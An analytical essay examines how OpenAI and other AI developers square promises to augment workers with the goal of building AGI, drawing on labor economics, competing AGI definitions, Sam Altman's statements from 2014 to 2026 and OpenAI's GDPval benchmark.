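# How AI developers reconcile the promise to augment workers with the goal of building general intelligence

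## What augmentation, automation and general intelligence mean

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tell workers and governments that AI will help people do their jobs. Several of them also aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, and some of their executives have forecast large job losses. Whether a company can sincerely promise to help workers while pursuing AGI depends largely on what "augmentation", "automation" and "general intelligence" mean, and companies, economists and computer scientists use these terms differently.

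The same text can contain both messages. On June 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit*, a plan by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want", since it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. A few paragraphs later, they listed the company's main goals, which include an automated AI researcher that does more and more of the research process itself, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. The post doesn't make clear whether OpenAI plans to help office workers with their jobs or to automate those jobs.

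### Tasks, jobs and the accounting clerk

Labor economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A task is one piece of work, such as entering a payment in a ledger. Automation means a machine does a task a worker used to do. Augmentation means a machine makes a worker more productive at tasks the worker still does. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) gives an example of each from electrical work: an electric cable stripper augments the electrician who used to strip cable by hand, while a robot that installs the cable on its own automates the work.

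That distinction is easier to apply to a task than to a job. In 1980, accounting clerks spent much of their time recording transactions, reconciling bank statements and compiling tables, and computers took over a lot of this work in the next few decades. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) reports that the number of American bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their average real wage rose from $13.07 an hour to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks also did plenty of routine work that computers could handle, but their numbers rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million over the same period and their pay fell from $14.30 an hour to $12.43.

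Autor and Thompson explain the difference by which tasks computers left to people. In the accounts office, computers took over the simpler tasks and left problem-solving that needs training, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. In the stockroom, computers took over the tasks that needed some know-how and left counting and shelving, which almost anyone can do. They found the same pattern across 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and rating each task's expertise by how rare and field-specific its vocabulary was. They concede that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for a more ordinary reason, which is that each clerk could do far more and employers already had all the accounting they wanted.

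Computers both augmented accounting clerks and automated some of their work. In 1985, a software company could truthfully have told clerks that its product would make them more productive and better paid, and told their employers that they would need about a third fewer clerks.

Automation sometimes leaves no job to improve. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) describes a nineteenth-century undertaker who invented an automatic telephone switch, supposedly because he suspected the local operator of sending his customers to her husband, a rival undertaker. Connecting calls was most of an operator's work, and the occupation, which once employed over 200,000 Americans, has almost disappeared.

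### One tool, different workers

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that one worker's automation is often another's augmentation. Their best case is the London taxi driver, who has to memorize the city's streets for a test that takes three or four years of study. Navigation apps now do this for free, and taxi drivers' wages have fallen. But the same apps let almost anyone with a car do the work. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people drive for Uber. (That comparison flatters the app somewhat, since many Uber drivers work only part-time.)

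They support this with a small model. Each unit of output takes an hour of a hard task and an hour of an easy one. Only skilled workers can do both, and everyone else is useful only for the easy task, so firms without AI hire only skilled workers. Suppose an AI does the hard task at a cost of *c* per unit, and splitting the work between the AI and a person wastes a fraction *β* of the output. If a worker could earn *w* an hour elsewhere, using the AI is profitable when (1 − *β*)(1 − *c*) > *w*.

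Suppose *β* = 0.2, *c* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.4, and each person works two hours. Before the AI arrives, a skilled worker makes one unit and earns between 0.8 and 1, while an unskilled worker earns 0.8 outside the trade. Afterwards, anyone can make 1.6 units by spending both hours on the easy task. The AI costs 0.64 of those units, which leaves up to 0.96 for wages. An unskilled worker gains up to 0.16, and a skilled worker who used to earn the full 1 loses at least 0.04. Most workers in the model gain, even though the AI replaces a human at a task and wasn't designed to augment anyone.

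The result holds only if there is an easy task that the AI cannot do. Similarly, the accounting clerks' higher wages depended on some work still requiring a person. Disagreements about AGI and jobs are largely about how much of that work will remain.

Whether a tool augments or automates work also depends on its design and how people use it. Acemoglu and his co-authors imagine two AI products for aircraft mechanics. One uses a camera on the technician's hard hat to follow the work and dictate each step, so that an airline can hire people with no certificate and pay them less. The other suggests tests, fills in the paperwork and helps a trained mechanic with rare faults. A similar split already appears in the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found automation patterns in 77% of the transcripts from Claude's programming interface, which businesses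 use to build the model into their own software, and augmentation patterns in 12%. In the ordinary chat product, the split was nearly even.

In those percentages, the words have another meaning. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the method, classified conversations. It counted going back and forth on a draft, or learning something, as augmentation, and handing over the whole request as automation. The researchers acknowledge that they could not see what people did with the output. If a clerk hands Claude an entire bank reconciliation, that counts as automation even if she keeps her job and gets a raise, while refining a report with Claude counts as augmentation even if her firm then lets a colleague go.

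Augmentation in the economists' sense does not guarantee better pay either. If better tools let electricians install twice as much cable but the price of installation drops by more than half, the electricians earn less. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call the effect of labor-augmenting technology on wages ambiguous, and they reserve the label "unambiguously pro-worker" for technology that creates new tasks. Gans, in a newsletter post about their proposal, sees a paradox in its central definition. They want AI that makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people the same capability makes it less scarce.

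### AGI as OpenAI defines it

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

"Autonomous" is the word in the Charter's definition that is furthest from augmentation. Augmentation needs a worker who still does the task with a machine's help, while a highly autonomous system does the task without a worker. An accounting program that waits for a clerk to type in the invoices does not qualify as highly autonomous, however much time it saves her. *The OpenAI Mission*, a post by OpenAI founders Brockman and Sutskever, uses the blunter term "automated systems". In *AI for human agency*, OpenAI uses nearly the same phrase as the Charter to describe work done by people, saying that heavy users of ChatGPT can "produce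 more economically valuable work".

"Outperform" sets a higher bar than matching people, and a much higher one than assisting them, but it leaves out cost. A system could keep accounts better than any clerk but be too expensive to run, or a regulator could insist on a human signature, and the clerk would still have a job. So a system can meet the definition before it displaces anyone, and in principle it might never displace anyone.

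"Most" is the vaguest of the three terms, because the Charter doesn't specify whether it means most tasks, jobs, hours or wages. If AI outperforms people at most tasks but the exceptions are spread across every occupation, nearly every job will still include some work for people, and the history of accounting clerks might repeat itself. The history of telephone operators is a better guide if AI outperforms people at every task in most jobs. The Charter also doesn't exempt manual work, so on a strict reading, a system that could do all office work might still not qualify.

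Critics tend to read OpenAI's definition as a plan. An opinion piece in Time, *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, quotes it as the stated goal of the major AI companies and concludes that AI will probably do the reader's work better and cheaper. Reading the definition as a plan goes further than the text, which describes a capability, not a decision to dismiss anyone. But it doesn't go much further, because by this definition OpenAI succeeds technically when someone who needs work done would usually get a better result from a machine than from a person.

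### AGI without the work

Other definitions of AGI don't refer to work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of "a well-educated adult". It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, long-term memory and visual processing, taken from a standard psychological model of human intelligence. The paper says that its definition concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that a system's score does not directly predict automation. Its separate term for the economic idea, "Replacement AI", includes the cost condition that OpenAI left out, since it means AI that performs almost all tasks "more effectively and affordably" and makes human labor obsolete.

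*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), also lists ten faculties, eight basic ones plus problem solving and social cognition. It proposes comparing AI systems on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and leaves economic impact to other tests, run on real workflows. OpenAI has a definition of this type too. Its "About" page, under the heading *Our vision for the future of AGI*, described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

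Other definitions are financial. *AGI*, a primer from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mentions one that requires $100 billion in profits and another that requires 10% growth in world output. METR's own working definition is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level.

A company that defines AGI by cognition can truthfully say that its goal doesn't refer to anyone's job, but this probably makes less practical difference than it sounds. A machine that reasons, remembers, plans and deals with people as well as an educated adult could do most of what an accounting clerk does, whether or not its makers had accounting in mind. The earliest definition in the literature already linked such systems to human work. Burnell and his co-authors recount that Mark Gubrud wrote in 1997 of systems usable wherever "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed".

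### What would count as a contradiction

A lot of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different kinds of statements, four of which appear in the June 2026 post. An aim is what a company is trying to bring about. A forecast is what it expects to happen, whether or not it wants that outcome. A product claim describes what its software does for a customer, usually now, and a policy position is a view about what governments or others should do.

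| Kind of statement | Example from Altman and Pachocki | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher | OpenAI is not really trying to |
| Forecast | By March 2028, AI systems working with staff may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research | Very little, because of the "may" |
| Product claim | AI can help someone navigate a medical bill | It gets the bill wrong |
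| Policy position | An international organization should make it possible to slow frontier development when needed | OpenAI does not believe this, or lobbies against it |

Two statements from different rows can seem to conflict without either being false. An executive can sincerely forecast mass unemployment, hope to avoid it, sell a product that helps accountants this year and ask the government for a better safety net.

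Two statements contradict each other only if they concern the same work, the same period and the same degree of automation, and cannot both be true. A company would contradict itself, for example, if it told a legislature that it expected no net loss of jobs while its revenue plan counted on customers cutting their payrolls. The two OpenAI texts don't contradict each other, because Altman and Pachocki reject *entirely* automating *everything*, while the Charter's definition requires only that machines outperform people at *most* work. A world in which machines do nine tenths of today's paid work better than people is consistent with both.

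A developer can truthfully say that its AI augments workers and that it aims to build general intelligence, and still leave a listener with a false belief. This seems a more likely fault than outright contradiction. "Our AI helps accountants" is a claim about a present product, but a student deciding whether to train as an accountant will hear it as a forecast about the next thirty years. If the company expects something quite different over those years and knows who is listening, it has misled her even though its claim is true.

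It also matters where a company makes a statement. A charter is good evidence of what the founders wanted when they wrote it, and it influences whom the company hires and what those people think they are building. But the company can rewrite it. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the word "safely" disappeared from the mission statement when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out a newer list that April and said the company would be open about when, how and why its principles change, but this does not commit the company to keeping them the same.

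An executive speaking off the cuff in an interview may reveal what he actually expects, but he speaks only for himself, and a frightening forecast about AI also advertises how powerful the product is. Marketing writers choose the most favorable true examples, so their pages are decent evidence that a product can help someone but almost no evidence about how many people it will displace. Internal plans are better evidence of a company's aims, because managers use them to assign money and staff. However, outsiders rarely see these plans, and companies write the published versions with an audience in mind.

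Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it files a securities registration document called an S-1. Investors can sue over material statements in it that were false or misleading when the company made them. If a company tells investors there that its market is the work people now do for wages, that therefore carries more weight than an optimistic blog post. Lawyers put nearly everything that could go wrong in the S-1's list of risks, so a warning there about job losses shows that the company considered them worth disclosing but is little evidence of how likely it thinks they are.

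Contracts can bind a company more tightly. Software developer Simon Willison quotes an agreement under which Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would verify the claim. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

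## OpenAI's Charter and its statements about work

Sam Altman published the blog post *Technology and wealth inequality* in January 2014, before he helped found OpenAI in December 2015. He told readers to assume that computers would replace "effectively all manufacturing" and most rote work of any kind. If nobody could find a new kind of work for billions of people, he wrote, the world would face "a new idle class", and governments would have to give those people money. He calculated that paying every American adult $15,000 a year would cost about $3.5 trillion, a little over a fifth of GDP, and guessed that cuts to existing benefits might cover half of that.

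Altman's comment about an idle class was conditional, though. In the same post, he pointed out that the steam engine and the factory had put a lot of people out of work, but that they had found other things to do. This time, he thought, there might be lots more programmers and startups. He also doubted that cash would be enough, because he believed most people want to be productive. He made one exception to this optimism, writing, "If really great AI comes along, all bets are off", and less than two years later he was trying to build that kind of AI.

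### What the Charter promises

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that AGI, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. OpenAI "will attempt to directly build" such systems, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if it helped somebody else to do so. An April 10 article in The Next Web, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), slightly misdescribed the mission as developing these systems. The distinction has mattered little in practice, because OpenAI has been trying to build AGI ever since.

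Apart from its definition of AGI, the Charter contains nothing about jobs, wages or unemployment. Its closest commitment is to use any influence OpenAI gains over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". People can benefit from a technology through higher pay, cheaper goods or government payments, and OpenAI didn't specify which it meant. An accounting clerk who lost her job to AGI and then lived well on a public dividend would count as a success under the Charter. Since OpenAI's founding promise didn't include augmenting workers, the company can't have broken such a promise.

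In one unusually concrete commitment, the Charter says that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

### From the price of labor to "things to do"

Altman wrote about work again in a March 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. He expected software to read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, to do assembly-line work within ten, and to do "almost everything" in the decades after that. He wrote that the price of many kinds of labor "will fall toward zero" once powerful enough AI "joins the workforce". He predicted that more power would shift from labor to capital and that, without new policies, "most people will end up worse off than they are today".

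In this essay, cheap labor both lowers prices and threatens wages. Altman wanted the price of housing, education, food and everything else to halve every two years, which would cut a $32,000 tuition bill to $1,000 in a decade. He thought this was possible because labor drives the cost of many stages of production. If robots can build a house from materials they mine and refine on site, the house costs about as much as renting the robots. But a clerk's salary is also a labor cost, and if her work sells for nothing, she can't pay even a $1,000 bill with her wages. Altman therefore proposed taxing companies and land and sharing out the proceeds, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* puts at $13,500 a year per person.

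Altman also made more cheerful forecasts. At a New York Times conference on work, he predicted that "entire classes of jobs" would disappear for good but that more meaningful "human to human jobs" would replace them, according to Futurism. He suggested that every student might have an individual teacher. In June 2023 he told an audience in India that some jobs would go, but that the world wanted far more software than it was getting. Even if AI made every developer three times as efficient, he said, the extra code would fall far short of demand (Fortune, 2023). This is a version of the Jevons argument, the claim that when AI makes a kind of work cheaper, demand for it can grow enough to keep or add jobs.

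By 2024, Altman's essays regularly conceded some job losses and then reassured the reader. In *The Intelligence Age*, published on September 23 of that year, he expected "a significant change in labor markets (good and bad)" but thought most jobs would change more slowly than people assume. Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* quotes the passage where he says he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do", even if those things don't look like real jobs to people today.

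In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares this essay with one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and finds that both use what Barkett calls "qualified acknowledgment", in which the writer admits a real risk and then makes it part of an optimistic story. This fairly describes how Altman writes about jobs. Barkett also makes the larger claim that such essays help to create the companies' authority over the future they describe. That is harder to assess because, as Barkett accepts, a close reading of two essays can't show whether anyone believed them.

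In *Reflections*, from January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. He had used nearly the same phrase in 2021 for the event that would push the price of labor toward zero, but he did not repeat that warning in *Reflections*. He wrote instead that putting "great tools in the hands of people" leads to good and widely shared outcomes. In an interview that Fortune (2025) covered the same month, he said, "We always find new jobs".

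A month later, in *Three Observations*, Altman asked readers to imagine an AI agent that could do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. The agent, which he called a "virtual coworker", would need lots of supervision and be surprisingly bad at some things. He then asked readers to imagine a million of them, and others like them "in every field of knowledge work". He repeated that people would find new things to do, though these "may not look very much like the jobs of today". He also kept part of the 2021 warning, writing that AI could easily upset the balance of power between workers and the owners of capital, and that preventing this might take early intervention.

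*The Gentle Singularity*, which Altman published on June 10, 2025, listed "whole classes of jobs going away" among the "very hard parts" of the transition. He expected the world to get rich so quickly that it could consider policies it could never have afforded before. He also suggested that people might stay in demand because humans are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger TheZvi objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

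In June 2025, Altman wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would look at modern office work and conclude that people have "fake jobs". He used the farmer again at OpenAI's developer conference, when an interviewer asked about a billion jobs disappearing before new ones arrive. According to Futurism's *Altman Reality*, he replied that the farmer would probably say "that's not real work". This doesn't answer the question, because it compares the world before a transition with the world long after it, and the interviewer had asked about the people living through the transition.

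None of these reassurances contradicts the 2021 essay. People can have plenty to do while the market price of their labor falls toward zero, and many retired people are happily occupied without paid work. Altman sometimes said "jobs" in interviews, but in his essays he mostly promised "things to do", which is a much easier promise to keep because it doesn't require that people be paid.

### The first five months of 2026

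Altman made some of his strongest forecasts yet at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that by the end of 2028, more of "the world's intellectual capacity" could be inside data centers than outside them. He also said OpenAI believed that early versions of true superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, might be only a couple of years away. At some point, he said, such a system would run a major company better than any executive could, "certainly me". *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "It'll be very hard to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. He followed this with his usual reassurance that "We always find new and better things to do".

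Altman was gloomier in March, when he said that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labor and capital, and that this changes if people in many current jobs can't outwork a GPU. He had no solution and doubted that anyone else did, Fortune (2026) reported. On April 6, OpenAI published a 13-page paper of policy ideas for the arrival of superintelligence. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), OpenAI wanted the world to rethink everything from the tax system to the length of the workday. The same month, Altman said he no longer believed in a universal basic income as much as he once had. AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income* recounts that he said a fixed cash payment might be useful but doesn't address what people will really need. This was a smaller change than it sounded, because he had already worried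 in 2014 that cash wouldn't be enough.

In "Our principles", published on April 26, Altman restated OpenAI's mission and listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He came closest to discussing work in the section on prosperity, where he expected people with easy access to AI to "find new ways to generate value" and thought governments "may need to consider new economic models" so that everyone could take part. He did not write about jobs, and he no longer warned that most people could end up worse off.

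Altman also hardly used the word AGI in the principles. It appears 12 times in the Charter, by the count in Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, and twice in the principles, which are about twice as long. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) concluded that Altman had "rhetorically defused" AGI as the holy grail and now presented AI more as a tool that is already changing work, education and administration.

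That is a reasonable description of the tone, but the number of AGI mentions is weaker evidence about OpenAI's ambitions. *The Gentle Singularity* had already mentioned AGI only once, in June 2025, and nobody could have read it as a retreat. It mentioned superintelligence five times, and in it Altman called OpenAI "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. In the April principles, he still wanted to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. The June plan, six weeks later, mentioned AGI six times.

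In his clearest statement of the augmentation message, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate" people, not "entities to replace them" (Neowin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*). The post dates from late April or the first days of May 2026. LatestLY's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Elevate Not Replace Humans* had covered it by May 10, and the economics blogger Noah Smith, writing in May, said Altman had made the declaration "the other day".

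In the post, Altman said the aim was to build tools, not replacements. He also predicted that "jobs doomerism" is "likely long-term wrong", because people will find new and more fulfilling work. Since the prediction is qualified by both "likely" and "long-term", it is compatible with a decade of poor job prospects in a field such as accounting. Altman added that people who don't want to work hard won't have to, and can still have an "amazing life of prosperity". This presented not working as a choice, a change from the idle class described in 2014.

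On May 26, speaking by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Altman said that he and his colleagues had been "roughly right" about the technology since ChatGPT's launch in 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by now and was "delighted to be wrong". Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026) also reports his prediction that there won't be the kind of "jobs apocalypse" that some other AI companies talk about.

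Altman gave no employment figures to support this and relied mainly on his own experience. He had let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails, found that he and his correspondents cared about dealing with a person, and gone back to writing some replies himself. From this he inferred that many jobs have a "human part" that AI won't replace. The idea is plausible, and he had made the same point earlier about "human to human jobs" and people's hard-wired concern for each other. But people who write to a chief executive want to hear from him in particular, whereas few people care who does work such as reconciling their bank statements.

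Altman admitted less than the headlines suggested. He had been wrong about how many entry-level jobs would be gone by May 2026, but he said of the wider risk that "it still may" happen. His admission is also a little hard to reconcile with *The Intelligence Age*, in which he had told the public that most jobs would change more slowly than most people think. Either he expected entry-level office work to be an exception, or he was more worried in 2024 than he said publicly.

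### The June plan, line by line

Thirteen days after the Sydney talk, OpenAI published *Built for broad benefit*. Altman and Pachocki open with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s, after which people no longer had to haul water or wash clothes by hand. The example favors their case because the work being automated was mostly unpaid chores. Their list of what AI can help people do includes learning a skill, caring for an aging parent, understanding a legal or financial decision and starting a small business, but none of the examples shows an employee doing her job. Some of these uses might reduce the demand for employees, since people used to pay an accountant or a lawyer to explain such decisions.

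Besides the line against entirely automating everything, only one sentence in the plan clearly limits automation. Altman and Pachocki write that OpenAI's systems should let people do more of the things they choose and should not "replace human judgment about what matters". This protects judgment rather than jobs, since an AI could replace several people by closing a company's books, filing its taxes and drafting its annual report without replacing anyone's judgment about what matters. They also write that AI should not become "untethered" from people's goals, but that is a limit on AI escaping human control, and a firm with no staff except its owner could meet it.

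OpenAI's promises of automation are more specific than its promises to augment workers. The clearest describes an automated AI researcher, which is also supposed to remain "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". OpenAI expects that within a few years, AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress. The faster growth it wants would also be hard to achieve without machines taking over many tasks.

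If "AGI" still has the Charter's meaning, the "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth might be very good for the clerk as a consumer and as the founder of a small business. But it would be a problem for her as an employee, because her employer could also get one.

Altman and Pachocki argue that the human role becomes more important as AI improves. They expect people to set direction, make tradeoffs, apply judgment and contribute values, taste and care, with "deciding what is worth doing" a key role in the long term. This is OpenAI's most definite statement in the plan about what will be left for people, but it leaves open how many people will be needed. In an accounts department with one manager and nine clerks, the manager does most of the deciding. If AI agents take over the clerks' tasks, perhaps all ten people become managers of agents and the firm sells ten times as much accounting. Or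 perhaps one person decides what is worth doing and the agents do it. The plan gives no reason to expect the first outcome over the second.

It's also unclear why people would keep this role on merit. Deciding what is worth doing is a large part of a chief executive's job, and Altman had said in New Delhi that superintelligence would eventually do that job better than he could. The more charitable reading is that people should decide because it is their world, whether or not a machine would choose better. That seems right as a principle, and it fits the paper's position that people, institutions and societies should shape the future. But it is an argument about who should have authority, and people can have authority without being paid for it, as voters do.

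The plan does not discuss employment, wages or layoffs. The word "job" appears once, where Altman and Pachocki write that frontier capability is "only part of the job", meaning OpenAI's own work. They write that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates, but do not specify whether that share would come through work.

### Altman's statements since June

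In July 2026, Altman told the "Relentless" podcast that technology never delivers the promised leisure and that he didn't expect AI to change this. He said people in a world with superintelligence would be "much busier" than they had expected, and would complain about it but secretly be happy. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*, criticized the remark because employees already report that AI makes them work harder. The remark also makes OpenAI's April suggestion of rethinking the length of the workday less convincing.

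On David Senra's podcast in August, Altman criticized the AI industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses while failing to explain AI's benefits. He preferred to talk about personal freedom and empowerment, including the chance for more people to start small businesses, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026).

At the end of September, Altman called for AI that extends human abilities and doesn't only automate tasks, and he rejected the comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution, according to iProfesional's *Sam Altman rechazó comparar la IA con la Revolución Industrial* (2026). The word "only" implies that AI will automate tasks too. His rejection of the comparison is surprising because he had used it for years to reassure people. He cited the steam engine and the factory in 2014, and in June 2025 he called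 job change after the Industrial Revolution "a good recent example" of how people adapt. Without that precedent, the forecast that people will find new work has less historical support.

### Whether the Charter still applies

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with no note that anything had replaced it. Altman doesn't mention it in "Our principles", so OpenAI has two lists of principles and presents each as the one that guides its work. The Charter is not a contract with the public, so it is in force only in the sense that OpenAI still professes to follow it. In 2018 the company wrote that the Charter would guide it throughout AGI's development, and it hasn't withdrawn that statement. But Altman promised in April to be open about such changes, and failing to explain how the new list relates to the old one was a poor start.

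Having both lists matters most where they differ. Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate" with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety or societal problems before going further. This is vaguer than the Charter's promise to stop competing, because it sets no threshold and doesn't oblige OpenAI to help a rival. Anyone can still cite the Charter to hold OpenAI to the older promise, but an OpenAI executive who finds that promise inconvenient can cite the principles instead.

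The mission is the same in the Charter and both 2026 documents, but the meaning of AGI has loosened. In *Three Observations*, Altman called it "a weakly defined term" and used it for a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields", without mentioning economically valuable work. Neither of the 2026 documents defines it. A company can change its goal without rewording its mission if the meaning of a key term changes. However, there is no good evidence that OpenAI has lowered its aim, and the talk of superintelligence suggests the opposite.

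### A change of tone, or more than that

Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot*, calls the shift by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "more evolution than revolution". He traces it from Altman's statements about an idle class in 2014 and the falling price of labor in 2021 to his forecasts in 2024 and 2025 that people would find new things to do. Altman's blog supports Smith's account, since it discussed new kinds of work before 2026. The optimism arguably goes back further than Smith allows, because Altman was already citing the steam engine in 2014.

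Smith also takes the cynical reading seriously. He notes that OpenAI talks about AGI less and less and has removed an AGI clause from its agreement with Microsoft, and that promising to help workers is much better politics than promising to replace them. TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* points out that the June plan appeared on the day OpenAI filed confidential paperwork to go public, which makes the plan easier to read as PR. Smith still likes the new pitch, because he thinks researchers who keep saying that AI will augment people may start to believe it, and may then build more AI that does.

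The view that Altman's forecasts have stayed the same is mostly right. He has long expected AI to destroy many jobs and people to find other things to do, and in 2026 he put more emphasis on people finding other things to do. But the April principles and the June plan differ from his earlier statements in more than tone. They leave out his warnings about labor and capital, which he was still making in March, and warn instead about concentrated power, a related danger that doesn't address what will happen to individual workers' pay.

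The claim about OpenAI's aims is also new. Altman's three 2025 essays contain plenty of optimism about work but no promise to avoid building replacements for workers. The distinction between "tools" and "entities" is a strange one for OpenAI to make, because in February 2025 Altman had asked the public to picture its agents as a million junior coworkers, and the automated researcher in the June plan is like a more senior coworker.

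## What OpenAI measures, sells and plans to automate

Unlike Altman's essays that year, OpenAI's policy paper *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (September 2025) came close to promising that the company's AI would not replace workers. According to the paper, everyone should be able to trust that the AI assistants they use at work "are intended to empower—not replace—them". The paper accompanied the launch of a certification program and a platform that matches employers with people who can use AI.

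It isn't clear whose intention this refers to. OpenAI designs the assistant, but an employer decides whether to keep the worker, and most of the duties in the paper fall on employers. OpenAI wants employers to give all their staff access to AI, pay for training time and teach people "what should stay human". It also asks community colleges to teach AI skills, governments to invest in training, and unions to help make sure that AI complements workers.

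OpenAI's own firmest commitment is to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. It could meet that target even if all 10 million later lost their jobs. The paper also calls for products that keep humans in charge of pivotal decisions, but it offers no way to check whether OpenAI's products do. Nothing in the paper would stop OpenAI from selling software to a firm that plans to cut staff.

In the paper's examples of future jobs, AI drafts work and a person makes the decisions. None of the jobs disappears, and most get a more impressive title. A bookkeeper, for example, becomes a "Financial Records Coordinator", who has ChatGPT suggest categories for transactions, draft polite requests for documents and explain why this month's profits changed. OpenAI says about 1.5 million Americans are in this line of work. It calls the examples "illustrative, not predictive".

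OpenAI argues that when AI makes a task cheaper, companies usually do more of it, so AI can create jobs as long as it is there "to help people, not replace them". This is more careful than the version of the Jevons argument that Altman gave in India in 2023. A footnote cites a Stanford study that found a relative decline of about 13% in the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. OpenAI calls this "important early evidence". In the more upbeat main text on the same page, OpenAI says the data so far show AI helping software developers, not replacing them.

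### GDPval, a test against professionals

That autumn, OpenAI researchers also published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that compares AI models with the kind of worker the policy paper was meant to reassure. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, the researchers picked the occupations with the largest total wages, considering only those in which at least 60% of tasks were digital. Workers in these 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

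OpenAI then hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or design drawings, and the professional's finished work. A typical task takes an expert most of a working day.

For 220 of these tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked the human's work against the models' work without being told which was which. A win means that the grader preferred the model's version, and a tie means that the grader thought it was as good as the human's. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok's responses occasionally included its name. It was also fairly subjective, and human graders agreed only 71% of the time.

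The best model in the first results was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, compared with 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. These figures are from 2025 and understate what AI can do now, because OpenAI has since built several stronger models.

GDPval comes close to testing the Charter's definition of AGI, and the phrase "economically valuable tasks" in the paper's subtitle nearly repeats the Charter's wording. A model that beat experienced professionals on most tasks in most of these occupations would meet a large part of the definition, at least for office work.

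The main thing GDPval doesn't measure is autonomy. Each task comes with precise instructions and ends with one delivery. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to figure out the context. GDPval also leaves out manual work, tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge and tasks that involve talking to other people. For example, it doesn't measure whether an accounting clerk knows which supplier always sends the wrong invoice and calls him about it.

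A test of augmentation would compare professionals who have AI with professionals who don't. OpenAI's jobs paper cites one such study of 5,179 customer support agents, in which agents resolved about 14% more issues per hour with an AI assistant, and novices about 34% more. GDPval's headline score instead compares AI models with professionals.

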